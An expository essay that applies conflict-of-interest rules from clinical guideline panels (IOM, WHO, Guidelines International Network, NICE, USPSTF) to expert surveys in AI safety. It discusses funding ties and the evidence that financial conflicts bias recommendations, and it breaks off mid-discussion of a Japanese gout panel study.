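# Applying conflict-of-interest rules from clinical guideline panels to expert elicitation in AI safety

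## What a conflict of interest is, and why it arises in AI safety surveys

A conflict of interest is a salary, shareholding, published position or other interest that creates a significant risk of improperly influencing someone's judgement in a particular task. Medicine has detailed rules on such conflicts for its guideline panels, which turn reviewed medical evidence into recommendations for care. AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, now also relies on group judgement. Researchers survey experts on which risks are gravest or which lines of research most deserve funding, and address the results to funders and policymakers. Many of the experts work for the companies being discussed, or depend on them for grants or access to models. The medical rules are an obvious place to look for a remedy.

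### Guideline panels and the origin of the rules

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for a defined medical situation, such as which drugs to give a patient with severe COVID-19. The National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2009) describes the usual procedure. A sponsor, most often a medical society, picks the topic, finds the money and appoints the panel. The panel decides which clinical questions to address and which outcomes matter. Panel members or a contractor then carry out a systematic review, finding and assessing the relevant studies by methods fixed in advance. The panel drafts recommendations, outside reviewers comment, and the sponsor publishes the final version. Insurers may use it to decide what to cover, and health plans may use it to measure doctors' performance.

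Most guideline panels have to use judgement even when the evidence review is good, because trials often leave out children, older adults and people with several illnesses. GRADE, a widely used method for rating the certainty of medical evidence and moving from it to recommendations, makes this judgement visible but does not remove it. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) explain in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* that panels using GRADE rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low, then issue a strong recommendation if nearly every informed patient would make the same choice, and a weak one if a minority would choose differently. The panel has to decide where the line between strong and weak falls, and a drug company can gain or lose a great deal from that decision.

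Clinical guideline authors often had ties to companies whose products they were evaluating. The National Academies chapter cites a 2002 survey by Choudhry and colleagues of 100 authors of 37 guidelines, in which 87 percent had some financial tie to industry and 59 percent had ties to companies whose products their guideline considered. Two of the 44 guidelines the team started with disclosed the authors' ties. Only 7 percent of the authors thought their own ties influenced their recommendations, but 19 percent thought their co-authors' ties did.

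A guideline on anaemia in chronic kidney disease had most of these problems. In 2006, 14 of the 16 panel members took fees or research money from at least one company with a stake in the outcome. The main funder was one of these companies, and the chair and co-chair both had financial ties to it. The panel recommended a higher dose of that company's drug. The guideline came out at the same time as a study linking this approach to worse outcomes for patients. The study's lead investigator had allegedly told the panel that the study had stopped early and advised it to wait for the results, but the panel went ahead.

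The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, appointed a 17-member committee because of concerns about objectivity and public trust, according to the National Academies' *Introduction* to the committee's 2009 report. The committee advised guideline panels to generally exclude people with conflicts and to refuse direct industry funding. It based this advice on its own judgement and experience because it found no systematic studies of whether panel members' ties changed what guidelines recommended.

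### A risk in a situation

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. Both terms still appear throughout the literature. A *primary interest* is the purpose of a professional activity, such as patients' welfare or the integrity of research. A *secondary interest* is anything else the professional stands to gain, such as money, advancement, recognition, or favours for friends or students. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

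Akl, Hakoum and colleagues (2022) compared 23 published definitions of conflict of interest in *A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest*. They replaced "primary interest" with "duty", meaning the specific task a person has taken on, and "secondary interest" with "interest", meaning any benefit to a person or attribute of a person, past, current or expected. An interest becomes a conflict only when it might distort a duty. A researcher who owns shares in a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) always has an interest, which becomes a conflict when the researcher has to judge, for example, how dangerous the developer's models are.

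The word "expected" matters because the prospect of a job is an interest, even before any money is paid. Akl and colleagues cite a study of medical reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs. Of 26 reviewers who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for a biopharmaceutical company. That figure doesn't show how they behaved while reviewing, but a reviewer who hopes for such a job has an interest. A doctoral student in AI who hopes to join a frontier developer next year has the same kind of interest, but no payment to disclose on a form.

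A conflict of interest exists whether or not the interest changed any answers, so calling something a conflict doesn't accuse anyone of bias or bad faith. Akl and colleagues reject the common phrase "potential conflict of interest" because a conflict is already a potential for bad judgement. People still take offence, and some critics make a serious case that rules burden many people because of the misconduct of a few, that a financial tie doesn't prove bias, and that it would be better to look for bias directly.

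The National Academies committee gave two reasons for basing conflict-of-interest rules on people's circumstances rather than their motives. First, outsiders usually can't establish motives, and a thorough attempt would be intrusive and slow. Second, most people who rely on a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may spot an error only after it has done harm. The second reason seems even stronger for AI forecasts than for drugs, because further trials can expose a bad drug recommendation, but nobody can soon check a stated probability of catastrophe.

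### Financial, intellectual and institutional conflicts

Akl and colleagues sort interests into seven types, four individual and three institutional. The last column of the table below extends their scheme to AI safety.

| Type of interest | Example in medicine | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: direct financial benefit | Fees, grants, patents or shares from a drug company | Salary or shares from a frontier developer; free access to its models |
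| Individual: benefit through professional status | A radiologist judges whether to screen more patients | A specialist judges whether to fund the specialism |
| Individual: intellectual | Having run a study under review, or taken a public position on it | Having invented the method under review, or campaigned for it |
| Individual: personal | Religious or political belief | Conviction that advanced AI should or should not exist |
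| Institutional: direct financial benefit | A hospital receives company grants or holds a patent | A university laboratory receives a developer's grant |
| Institutional: benefit through more services | A clinic earns money from the procedure under review | An organisation sells the safety tests under review |
| Institutional: non-financial | An institute specialises in one topic or advocates a cause | A nonprofit campaigns for a pause in AI development |

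An *intellectual conflict* comes from having authored, or publicly committed to, the work or view being judged. An *institutional conflict* comes from what a person's employer or funder stands to gain or lose. Akl and colleagues count an institutional interest only if the person knows about it, because people can't consider a benefit they are unaware of. They also separate a person's conflicts from the funding of the study itself. Assessing study funding means checking how far the funder took part in the study's design, conduct and reporting.

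Researchers disagree about whether non-financial interests should count as conflicts of interest. The 2009 committee concentrated on money because it is easier to identify, count and regulate, and did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does. A definition that includes non-financial interests could be used to exclude people for their views. Akl and colleagues mention examples in which the Food and Drug Administration is thought to have kept people off panels for an alleged intellectual conflict when what really set them apart was a position unfriendly to industry. A careless rule in AI safety could similarly remove every outspoken critic of the developers but keep the developers' quieter employees.

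Researchers have studied institutional conflicts less than individual ones. In *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026) found 48 publications on institutional conflicts at healthcare providers. All but one discussed direct payments to the institution, but only a third discussed indirect financial gains. They add that no single definition of conflict of interest is widely accepted, so the scheme above is a well-made proposal rather than a settled standard.

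Akl and colleagues suggest judging whether an interest amounts to a conflict by its relevance to the task, its nature (cash is riskier than educational support), its size and how recent it is. A large consulting fee received last month from the company whose model is under discussion rates high on all four criteria, while a small travel grant received five years ago from a different company rates low. The organisation running the exercise has to set the thresholds.

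### Expert elicitation and the Delphi study

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of expert judgements as ratings, rankings or probabilities. A Delphi study does this in several anonymous rounds, and experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants chose which of 24 AI risks they felt competent to judge. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the next round, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them, and could change their ratings. A third round repeated this, and 214 people completed all three. Anonymity removes the pressure of having a famous colleague in the room, but a participant's salary and reputation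 can still influence their answers.

Other elicitations need only one round. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to score areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score for each area, then used the scores to rank the areas for funders.

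Both teams sensibly steered experts towards subjects they knew, but this makes it likely that the people rating an area also work in it. In a guideline panel, a systematic review provides at least some check on how members' interests affect the conclusions. These surveys lack that check because their results are the experts' judgements themselves.

### Who employs and funds AI safety experts

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of such experts, about half of the 43 respondents who described themselves were in academia, and most of the rest were in industry or nonprofits. One named government as a primary affiliation. The survey was too small for these shares to represent the whole field, but these are the four usual kinds of employer.

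Frontier developers pay their safety researchers, often partly in shares. University researchers get their salaries elsewhere, but their laboratories may hold company grants or rely on a developer for computing power and early access to models. Akl and colleagues would list computing power and model access under non-monetary support or study supplies. This help is valuable, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidising access to frontier models. One of their respondents wanted funders to help academics and independent researchers work with such models.

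Nonprofits depend mostly on philanthropy from a handful of donors. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from 2026 whose figures are often best guesses, puts AI safety giving by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $400 million in 2025. That is over 70 percent of the total across the funders it lists, allowing for some double counting. It projects $1 billion from the same source in 2026. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn funds the smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund. A nonprofit researcher may therefore have no tie to any company and still know that next year's budget could depend on one foundation's view of a research area.

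Philanthropic money sometimes comes from within the AI industry. The *ai safety funder bulletin* projects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, about a seventh of the total it lists for that year. It also reports that the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and that an OpenAI cofounder runs the foundation's AI resilience team. A single organisation can also have both philanthropic and industry-backed funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. The supporters also include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body.

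Governments also employ experts, for example at the UK AI Security Institute. Civil servants hold no shares in their employer, but a government may have partnerships with developers or want its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. Akl and colleagues count official partnerships with companies as institutional interests.

### An interpretability researcher rates interpretability

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI developer works on interpretability, which means studying a neural network's internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. A survey team asks the researcher how highly funders should prioritize interpretability.

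The researcher's salary and any shares are direct financial interests. Professional status is another interest, because a growing field means better jobs and more demand for the researcher's skills. The researcher also has an intellectual interest, having published interpretability papers and argued for the approach in public, and may have a personal one, such as a firm belief that powerful AI is acceptable if people can understand it. The employer could gain from outside research it did not have to pay for, and from a public belief that interpretability will make its products safe. All of these interests bear directly on the question, but they need not be equally strong, and the $10 million in a survey like O'Brien and colleagues' might go entirely to other laboratories.

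One such person can change an area's ranking. In that survey, the area "validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th, with seven ratings on the funding question. If one of those seven people had answered 5 where a disinterested expert would have answered 3, the area's promise score would have risen by about 1.25 points, which is more than the 1.09 points between sixth place and 13th.

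Yet this researcher may know which methods failed and went unpublished, and whether a technique that works on small models fails on the largest ones. Someone who has run such a project also knows how much staff and computing power it takes, and so has a fair idea of what $10 million would buy. An academic without access to the developer's models would have to guess at much of this.

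## What the medical standards require

Guideline panels depend on insiders too. The specialists who know a drug best have often run its trials or advised its maker, and the rules are meant to let panels use their knowledge while limiting their influence on the result. Two of the main sets of rules, one from the Institute of Medicine and one from the Guidelines International Network (an association of guideline developers), are models for anyone who writes guidelines. Three more are the working rules of organisations that write their own guidelines: the World Health Organization (WHO), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, and the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a volunteer panel that makes recommendations on screening and other preventive care.

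### Two model standards

The US Congress requested the Institute of Medicine's standards for clinical guidelines in a 2008 law. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) explains that guideline writing had grown fast, with nearly 2,700 guidelines in one US database, and that groups used very different methods. The Institute's committee found no existing standards that covered everything it thought necessary, so it wrote eight of its own. Standard 2 deals with conflicts of interest, and the Institute of Medicine's summary (2011) divides it into four parts.

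Before the panel is selected, everyone under consideration gives the organisers a written list of interests that could lead to a conflict. The list covers current and planned activities, whether commercial, non-commercial, intellectual, institutional or involving patients and the public. Medical services count as commercial if a clinician earns a substantial part of their income from them, so a surgeon who mostly replaces hips must declare that work when being considered for a panel on hip replacement.

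Before the panel starts work, its members discuss all their conflicts together. Each member has to explain to their colleagues how their own conflict could affect the process or a particular recommendation, which is harder than filling in a form.

The third part is divestment. Members sell any investments they or their families hold in organisations whose interests the recommendations could affect. They also do not serve on those organisations' advisory boards or take part in their marketing.

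Under the fourth part, which covers exclusion, panel members should have no conflicts "whenever possible". The Institute accepts that some panels can't do their work without conflicted members, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the service under review. These members may make up only a minority of the panel. The chair and co-chairs should have no conflicts, and funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

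Standard 2 sets no minimum sum, no look-back period (how far back a declaration goes) and no rule on recusal. On a panel of 15, seven members could have conflicts and still vote on the recommendations those conflicts concern.

The Guidelines International Network published nine principles in October 2015. It then had 100 member organisations and 127 individual members from 48 countries, according to the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015). In brief, guideline developers should:

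1. make every effort to keep people with direct financial conflicts, or relevant indirect ones, off the panel;
2. define a conflict before forming the panel, and apply the definition to every member;
3. use standard declaration forms;
4. publish members' interests where users of the guideline can easily find them;
5. have members update their declarations at each meeting and at regular intervals;
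6. appoint a chair with no direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts or, if that is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair to lead;
7. let conflicted experts discuss individual topics, with a balance of opinion among them;
8. keep anyone with a direct financial conflict out of decisions on the direction or strength of a recommendation;
9. make an oversight committee responsible for the rules.

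The paper that introduced the principles, *Guidelines International Network*, cites a definition of conflict of interest that includes academic advancement, income from clinical work and standing in the community as well as direct payment. These less direct gains matter when choosing members and chairs, but under principle 8 only members with a direct financial conflict lose their vote. They should also leave the room while the others decide a recommendation's direction and strength.

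The principles only partly cover institutional conflicts. They don't require the organisation sponsoring a guideline to declare its own interests, and their only provision for company money paid to a member's university is a suggestion that members list it on their forms if they know of it.

The principles also leave much open about the oversight committee. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care follows them, and its *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* describes how. Content experts joined the working group's discussions and reviewed drafts but had no vote. The oversight committee consisted of the task force's own chair and vice-chair and a director from the Public Health Agency of Canada, which funds the task force. Principle 9 allows this because it doesn't require overseers to be independent of the panel or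 its funder.

### What people have to declare

WHO collects a declaration of interests from every outside expert who contributes in a personal capacity. Under the second edition of its guideline handbook (WHO, 2014), this includes the evidence reviewers, the methods adviser and the technical writer as well as the panel. They complete the form before they receive a firm invitation or contract. It covers their own finances and those of a spouse or partner and children: paid work, speaking fees, patents, shares, and grants to them or their institution. They can leave out a single investment worth less than $5,000, and non-monetary research support, such as equipment, worth up to $1,000.

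WHO admits that these thresholds are arbitrary and that much smaller rewards can influence people. It keeps them because they are practical and most guideline organisations have similar ones.

The form also covers non-financial interests. WHO's examples are having published a study that the panel will assess, having taken a firm public position in an editorial or testimony, and belonging to an organisation that advocates a product or service under review. Staff read the form alongside the person's curriculum vitae, since either may include interests missing from the other. Under WHO's 2010 procedure for outside experts, anyone who refuses to complete a form can't take part.

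NICE (2018), last revised in November 2025, sets no minimum sum for declaring an interest. People declare any interest that a reasonable person might think relevant to the committee's work. A first declaration covers the previous 12 months and any interests the person knows are coming, such as a new research project. Older interests may also need to be declared if they could affect how the person sees the evidence, such as having written some of it or having helped to develop the technology under review. Shares in a managed fund don't count if the person has no say in what the fund buys, and having the disease in question doesn't count either.

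NICE staff also check an applicant's declaration against public sources, including published research and the drug industry's own register of payments to doctors. Members then get an email prompt before each meeting and a spoken one at the start. Those on standing committees also update their declarations every year.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) used to ask about a person's significant financial interests over the previous 12 months. Its 2008 form, *Appendix II*, defined "significant" as worth more than $10,000 or more than 5 percent of an organisation, counting the interests of a spouse and dependent children. The Task Force has since updated its policy. *Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Guidelines* (2018) describes the interviews and the review of ten similar organisations' rules that preceded the update. An ethics office in the government agency that supports the Task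 Force now reviews financial interests under federal ethics law.

That law also keeps the financial details confidential. The USPSTF's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures* for its November 2026 meeting list four recusals by name and topic, three of them on cervical cancer screening, but give no reason for any. They do report that two members had posted on social media about diet and weight, though most people would probably want to know the reasons for the recusals first.

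WHO publishes a summary of each person's interests and keeps the forms locked away for at least ten years. Under its 2010 procedure, staff describe sums in bands. Consulting fees of more than $10,000 a year from one company are "significant", and income under $1,000 is "minor". Staff classify shares by the number held, so more than 1,000 in one company is significant and fewer than 50 is insignificant. This is a poor measure because 40 shares in one company can be worth more than 1,000 in another.

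### Who decides what counts as a conflict

At WHO, the staff member responsible for the guideline and the director of their department assess the panel's declarations. They check that the form is complete, then ask whether the interest is relevant to the guideline and whether it poses a real risk. WHO treats the last question as much the hardest. To answer it, staff consider how likely the interest is to sway the person, given its value, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's power over decisions. They also consider how much harm a biased recommendation could do, given how many people it would affect, how badly, and how closely others will check the work. A fee that WHO could tolerate for a minor guideline might therefore be too large for one that affects the survival of millions.

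The 2010 procedure adds a balancing test. Staff weigh the size and type of the interest against the available safeguards, and may consider whether anyone else has the expertise. They should also ask whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might conclude that the expert's interest had tainted the work. If so, disclosure alone is not enough.

A weakness of WHO's arrangement is that the officer who decides whether a sought-after expert has a conflict is also responsible for getting the guideline finished. The handbook tells staff to consult WHO's ethics office "as needed", but WHO's internal manual requires them to do so whenever someone declares a potential conflict. A separate committee must also approve every finished guideline, and it rejects any that doesn't report how the team handled declarations.

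At NICE, a staff member agrees the final declaration with the applicant, and an appointment panel decides whether the person can join. Doubtful cases go to a director or, very rarely, to a special reference panel. For the USPSTF, agency staff sort non-financial interests into three levels, and the agency's ethics office and director decide on restrictions. Level 1 interests would not affect a member's judgement. Level 2 interests are relevant to the topic, but staff don't expect them to affect judgement, so the member announces them and takes part as normal. Level 3 interests may affect judgement and can lead to restrictions.

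### Full, limited or no participation

Once they know of a conflict, all three organisations can let the person participate fully with the interest declared, limit their participation, or exclude them. The organisations differ over which parts of participation they restrict first.

Guideline bodies differ in how they restrict members with conflicts of interest. Under NICE's "partial exclusion", a member can join the discussion or give advice, sometimes only by answering the committee's questions, but can't help develop the recommendation. The Guidelines International Network does much the same for financial conflicts. The USPSTF's mildest restrictions stop a member from leading the work on a topic or acting as its main spokesperson, but still let them vote. Only its strictest restrictions exclude them from discussion and voting. The NICE approach treats a conflicted vote as the main danger,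 while the USPSTF approach seems to put more weight on who frames the question and presents the answer, which could matter just as much if the other members rely on whoever prepared the topic.

WHO allows two forms of limited participation. A member may join every discussion but not help formulate particular recommendations, or may have to leave the room during both the discussion and the formulation. Under WHO's stricter internal manual, the member misses the entire part of the meeting affected by the conflict and has no access to the documents.

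WHO's handbook is inconsistent about which conflicts should keep someone off a panel. It lists three that "clearly preclude" membership: holding more than $5,000 of shares in a company whose product is under consideration, holding a patent on such a product, and having a partner or child who works for the manufacturer. Yet in its sample disclosure statements, a doctor with more than $5,000 of shares in the maker of an antiviral drug misses only the items on antivirals, and another, whose spouse works for a drug's manufacturer, leaves the room only when that drug is discussed.

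### The chair and the balance of the panel

All the rules are at least as strict for chairs as for ordinary members. NICE explains that chairs can influence the outcome more, and that it picks them for their skill at running a group and relies on the other members for specialist knowledge. The chair of a NICE committee on a single topic cannot have a direct interest, including a published opinion, in anything within the guideline's scope. NICE's standing committees consider many topics, so their chairs must have no direct financial interests in the products concerned, and NICE handles most other interests meeting by meeting.

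WHO bars chairs with financial conflicts but accepts that it may not find a chair without intellectual conflicts. In that case it wants co-chairs, or a chair and vice-chair, who hold different opinions. It also suggests appointing a methodologist, an expert in writing guidelines who is unlikely to have a stake in any treatment. Under the stricter 2010 procedure, in general only experts with no declared interests should chair.

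WHO follows the Institute of Medicine in saying that most panel members should have no conflicts, financial or otherwise. It warns against "committee stacking", in which people with one viewpoint choose members who will support a particular recommendation. When members with intellectual conflicts are essential, WHO looks for others known to disagree with them. NICE instead sets a limit for each person, and doesn't appoint anyone likely to miss more than half of the committee's discussions. When a committee adapts another body's guideline, usually no more than one or two members should have worked on the original.

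WHO applies its strictest rule to the team that carries out the systematic review, rather than to the panel. That team should have no conflicts of either kind. Panel members should generally not do the review or write the final guideline, so experts with strong views debate a summary of the evidence that someone else prepared.

### Funders and company employees

The Institute of Medicine's standard keeps funders out of the guideline's development but doesn't specify who may pay for it. WHO refuses direct or indirect commercial funding for guidelines, including money from trade associations and any organisation that is not at "arm's length" from a business. It also tells staff to find out where a potential funder's own money comes from. WHO does accept philanthropic money, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation helped pay for the handbook. A foundation whose wealth consisted mainly of shares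 in an affected company would be a hard case.

Under WHO's internal manual, employees of a company with an interest in a guideline may contribute only if the guideline would not be valid without their information or opinions. WHO then gives all interested companies an equal chance to contribute, reports their involvement, and excludes them from meetings that decide on final recommendations. The employees don't fill in a declaration of interests, because WHO treats them as speaking for the company and not as independent experts.

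People with conflicts of interest can also comment on drafts. WHO's handbook gives the example of asking a soft-drink company's representative to review a guideline on sugar. The panel learns what the industry will object to and judges each comment knowing where it came from. For an AI study that needs facts only a frontier developer has, asking the developer's staff to comment on drafts is more promising than recruiting them as ordinary participants.

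### What GRADE leaves to others

Under GRADE, whoever runs the guideline chooses the panel. WHO's annex on its methods lists the main factors that determine a recommendation's strength under GRADE: confidence in the evidence, people's values and preferences, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources required. Priority, equity, acceptability and feasibility may also count. None of these factors concerns the panel's own interests, so a panel made up entirely of the manufacturer's consultants could apply them all.

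The rules on conflicts come instead from guideline programmes in which GRADE's developers have played a large part. Holger Schünemann, a member of the GRADE working group, was lead author of the Guidelines International Network's principles and a main contributor to the WHO handbook's chapters on assessing evidence and developing recommendations. The handbook's separate chapter on interests takes its definition of an intellectual conflict from a 2010 paper by Gordon Guyatt, another GRADE developer, and colleagues, who were working on the American chest physicians' guideline on antithrombotic (clot-preventing) drugs. Readers therefore cannot tell how a guideline handled conflicts from the fact that it advertises its use of GRADE.

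### The rules side by side

| Rule | Institute of Medicine | WHO | Guidelines International Network | NICE | USPSTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold | None | $5,000 for declaring an investment | None in the principles | None | $10,000 or 5% ownership on the 2008 form; now under federal ethics law |
| Look-back period | None; covers current and planned activities | No fixed period in the handbook; recent employment counts | None in the principles | 12 months, or longer if an older interest could matter | 12 months on the 2008 form |
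| Intellectual conflicts | Count like any other conflict | Count; WHO balances them across the panel or limits the person's role | Count as indirect conflicts; no automatic loss of vote | Count as non-financial interests; NICE seeks a balance of views | Staff grade them at three levels |
| Share of conflicted members | A minority at most | A minority at most | As few as possible | No one likely to miss over half the discussions | Decided person by person and topic by topic |
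| Chair | No conflicts | No financial conflicts; others only if unavoidable | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts, or an unconflicted co-chair leads | Single-topic committee: no direct interests in the scope | Level 3 interests can stop a member leading a topic |
| Voting | No separate rule | Case by case | No vote with a direct financial conflict | No part in the decision under partial or complete exclusion | Lost only under the strictest restrictions |

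These differences can change the outcome for the same person. A cardiologist might have led a major trial of a drug, written an editorial recommending it, and taken a $3,000 consulting fee from the manufacturer 18 months ago. Under the Institute of Medicine's standard, the fee might go undeclared because the work is neither current nor planned, but the cardiologist's commitment to the drug would still be a conflict and would bar them from chairing the panel. The fee also falls outside NICE's 12-month period, but NICE would expect the cardiologist to mention the trial as an older interest. NICE could appoint them to a committee with a balance of views, but not to chair a committee on this topic.

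WHO staff would consider limiting the cardiologist's role because of both the consulting work and the trial. The USPSTF would grade the trial and editorial and refer the fee to the ethics office. Under the Guidelines International Network's principles, the cardiologist could vote on a recommendation based largely on their own trial unless the oversight committee still considered an 18-month-old fee a direct financial conflict.

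For AI safety, the most important disagreement between the standards is over intellectual conflicts, because the people who rate a research area usually work in it. A strict reading of the Institute of Medicine's standard would count most of them as conflicted and limit them to a minority of the panel. The Guidelines International Network's principles would still allow many of them to vote, as long as no company was paying them.

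### Pressure to revise the rules

The Institute of Medicine's standards for clinical guidelines are now more than a decade old. *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* (Wolfkiel et al., 2025) surveyed people who develop guidelines for US organisations, mostly medical societies. Of the 22 who answered general questions, only two thought the standards met current and future needs. Eleven thought most aspects were fine but should be open to review, and eight wanted some aspects reviewed now.

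Another 25 people reviewed each part of the standards. For Standard 2, 18 of them (72 percent) thought the rule on declarations before selection would hold now and in future, and 19 thought the same of the rule on discussion within the panel. Sixteen thought so of the divestment rule, and 16 of the limits on conflicted members. Four wanted those limits reassessed immediately.

Wolfkiel and colleagues name conflicts of interest among the areas of most concern, but their figures show less concern than that suggests. Every part of Standard 2 kept majority support, while only ten of the 25 respondents thought the rule on involving patients would hold. The samples are tiny, and the respondents work for organisations that have to pay for compliance and find the unconflicted experts, which gives them an interest in looser rules. Their requests are still informative, and one respondent wanted more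 guidance on managing intellectual conflicts in particular and on putting the standards into practice.

WHO's 2014 handbook is also due for replacement. WHO has added chapters to this second edition on subjects such as qualitative evidence and diagnostic tests. Its *Guidelines Review Committee* page lists an update as under development in 2025, but no third edition.

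## Whether conflicts change recommendations, and whether the rules are kept

The medical rules assume that panel members' interests can change what a panel recommends. The 2009 committee found no systematic studies of whether they do. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, searched three decades of medical literature and found 12 studies of guideline authors' interests. The studies counted financial ties, and several described guidelines whose authors seemed to benefit from their own recommendations, but none measured how ties affected recommendations in general or looked at intellectual conflicts. Better evidence has appeared since, though most of it has serious weaknesses.

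### Financial ties and favourable recommendations

The fullest account is a systematic review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. They looked for studies that compared how often documents with and without conflicts of interest favoured a drug or medical device. They found 21, covering 106 guidelines, 1,809 reports from advisory committees such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 340 opinion pieces and 497 narrative reviews (literature reviews without a systematic search). They also obtained unpublished data for 11 of the studies.

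Their main measure is the relative risk, which is the share of conflicted documents that were favourable divided by the share of unconflicted documents that were favourable. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.26 means conflicted documents were 26 percent more likely to be favourable. The results for financial conflicts were as follows.

| Type of document | Studies pooled | Relative risk | 95% interval | Number needed to read |
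|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 (86 guidelines) | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 (629 reports) | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 (284 pieces) | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 (457 reviews) | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four types | 13 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 7.1 |

The last column shows how many conflicted documents someone would have to read, instead of unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation. For guidelines, this corresponds to about 11 extra favourable ones in every 100.

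### How to read an interval that includes 1

A 95 percent interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the 86 guidelines, it runs from conflicted panels being 7 percent less likely to favour a product to 69 percent more likely. That range includes zero difference, so the data are consistent with financial ties having no effect. Lima and colleagues point out that a small effect in the opposite direction is also possible, and conclude that the influence of conflicts on recommendations "remains uncertain".

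The same interval does not show that ties are harmless. The data fit values near 1.26 best, and they fit a true value of 1.6 about as well as a true value of 1. If ties made no difference and the guidelines were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13 times in 100. That is too often to settle whether ties matter, but someone choosing between two otherwise equal guidelines would still have some reason to prefer the one without ties.

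The interval for all four types combined doesn't include 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned this combined analysis in advance, and it treats a medical journal editorial as comparable to a guideline that took two years to write. All four separate estimates are in the same direction, which somewhat strengthens the combined result.

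A more serious problem is that the conflicted and unconflicted documents may differ in other ways that affect their recommendations (confounding). Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies dealt with this inadequately. Many compared documents about different drugs, or about the same drug in different patients. If a drug works very well, its maker can afford to run many trials and pay many specialists to help, and guideline panels will rightly recommend it. Conflicts would then be associated with favourable recommendations even if the money had changed nobody's mind. Pooling more studies narrows the interval but doesn't remove this problem.

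Eleven of the studies relied entirely on authors' own declarations, so they probably counted some conflicted authors as unconflicted, which would usually shrink the measured difference between the groups. Nejstgaard and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of their own findings as low or very low, but they still interpret the results as showing an association between financial conflicts and favourable recommendations. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a summary of the same review, advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. This seems a sensible precaution, since a reader who follows it usually loses little if the association turns out to be spurious.

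Research on the studies and reviews that panels draw on gives firmer results. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a review in which industry-funded studies, mostly clinical trials, were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions (interval 1.19 to 1.51). For systematic reviews with industry funding or financially conflicted authors, the figure was 1.98 (interval 1.26 to 3.11). A panel without conflicts can therefore still make a slanted recommendation if it relies on slanted trials.

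None of the studies in the review had data on whether a conflicted chair matters more than a conflicted ordinary member. Documents in which most authors had conflicts were no more favourable than those in which a minority did, but there were too few documents for a reliable comparison. The rules that chairs should have no conflicts and that conflicted members should be a minority therefore still rest on judgement. Nejstgaard and colleagues also left out institutional conflicts, such as working at a university that collaborates with a company, so their figures don't cover an AI researcher whose laboratory depends on a developer's grant.

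### How individual committee members vote

The closest medical counterpart to an individual expert's answer in an AI survey is a committee member's vote. Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled three studies with 17,816 votes by members of advisory committees. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approving the drug or device, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.21. This effect is smaller than the one for guidelines, but the estimate is much more precise. If 60 percent of unconflicted members voted for a product, about 68 percent of conflicted members would, which is enough to change the result of a close vote.

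The FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules for committee members in 2008. A study that included only meetings from that year onwards found a weaker association than the other three studies of committee reports did. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest the stricter rules may be the reason, though one study can't establish this.

A newer study found no sign of bias towards industry within a single panel. Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, describe a Japanese panel on gout and high uric acid. Its rules let members who had received between 500,000 and 5 million yen from companies join the discussion but not vote. This barred eight of the 26 members from voting on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid, but the organisers asked them to vote anyway as an experiment.

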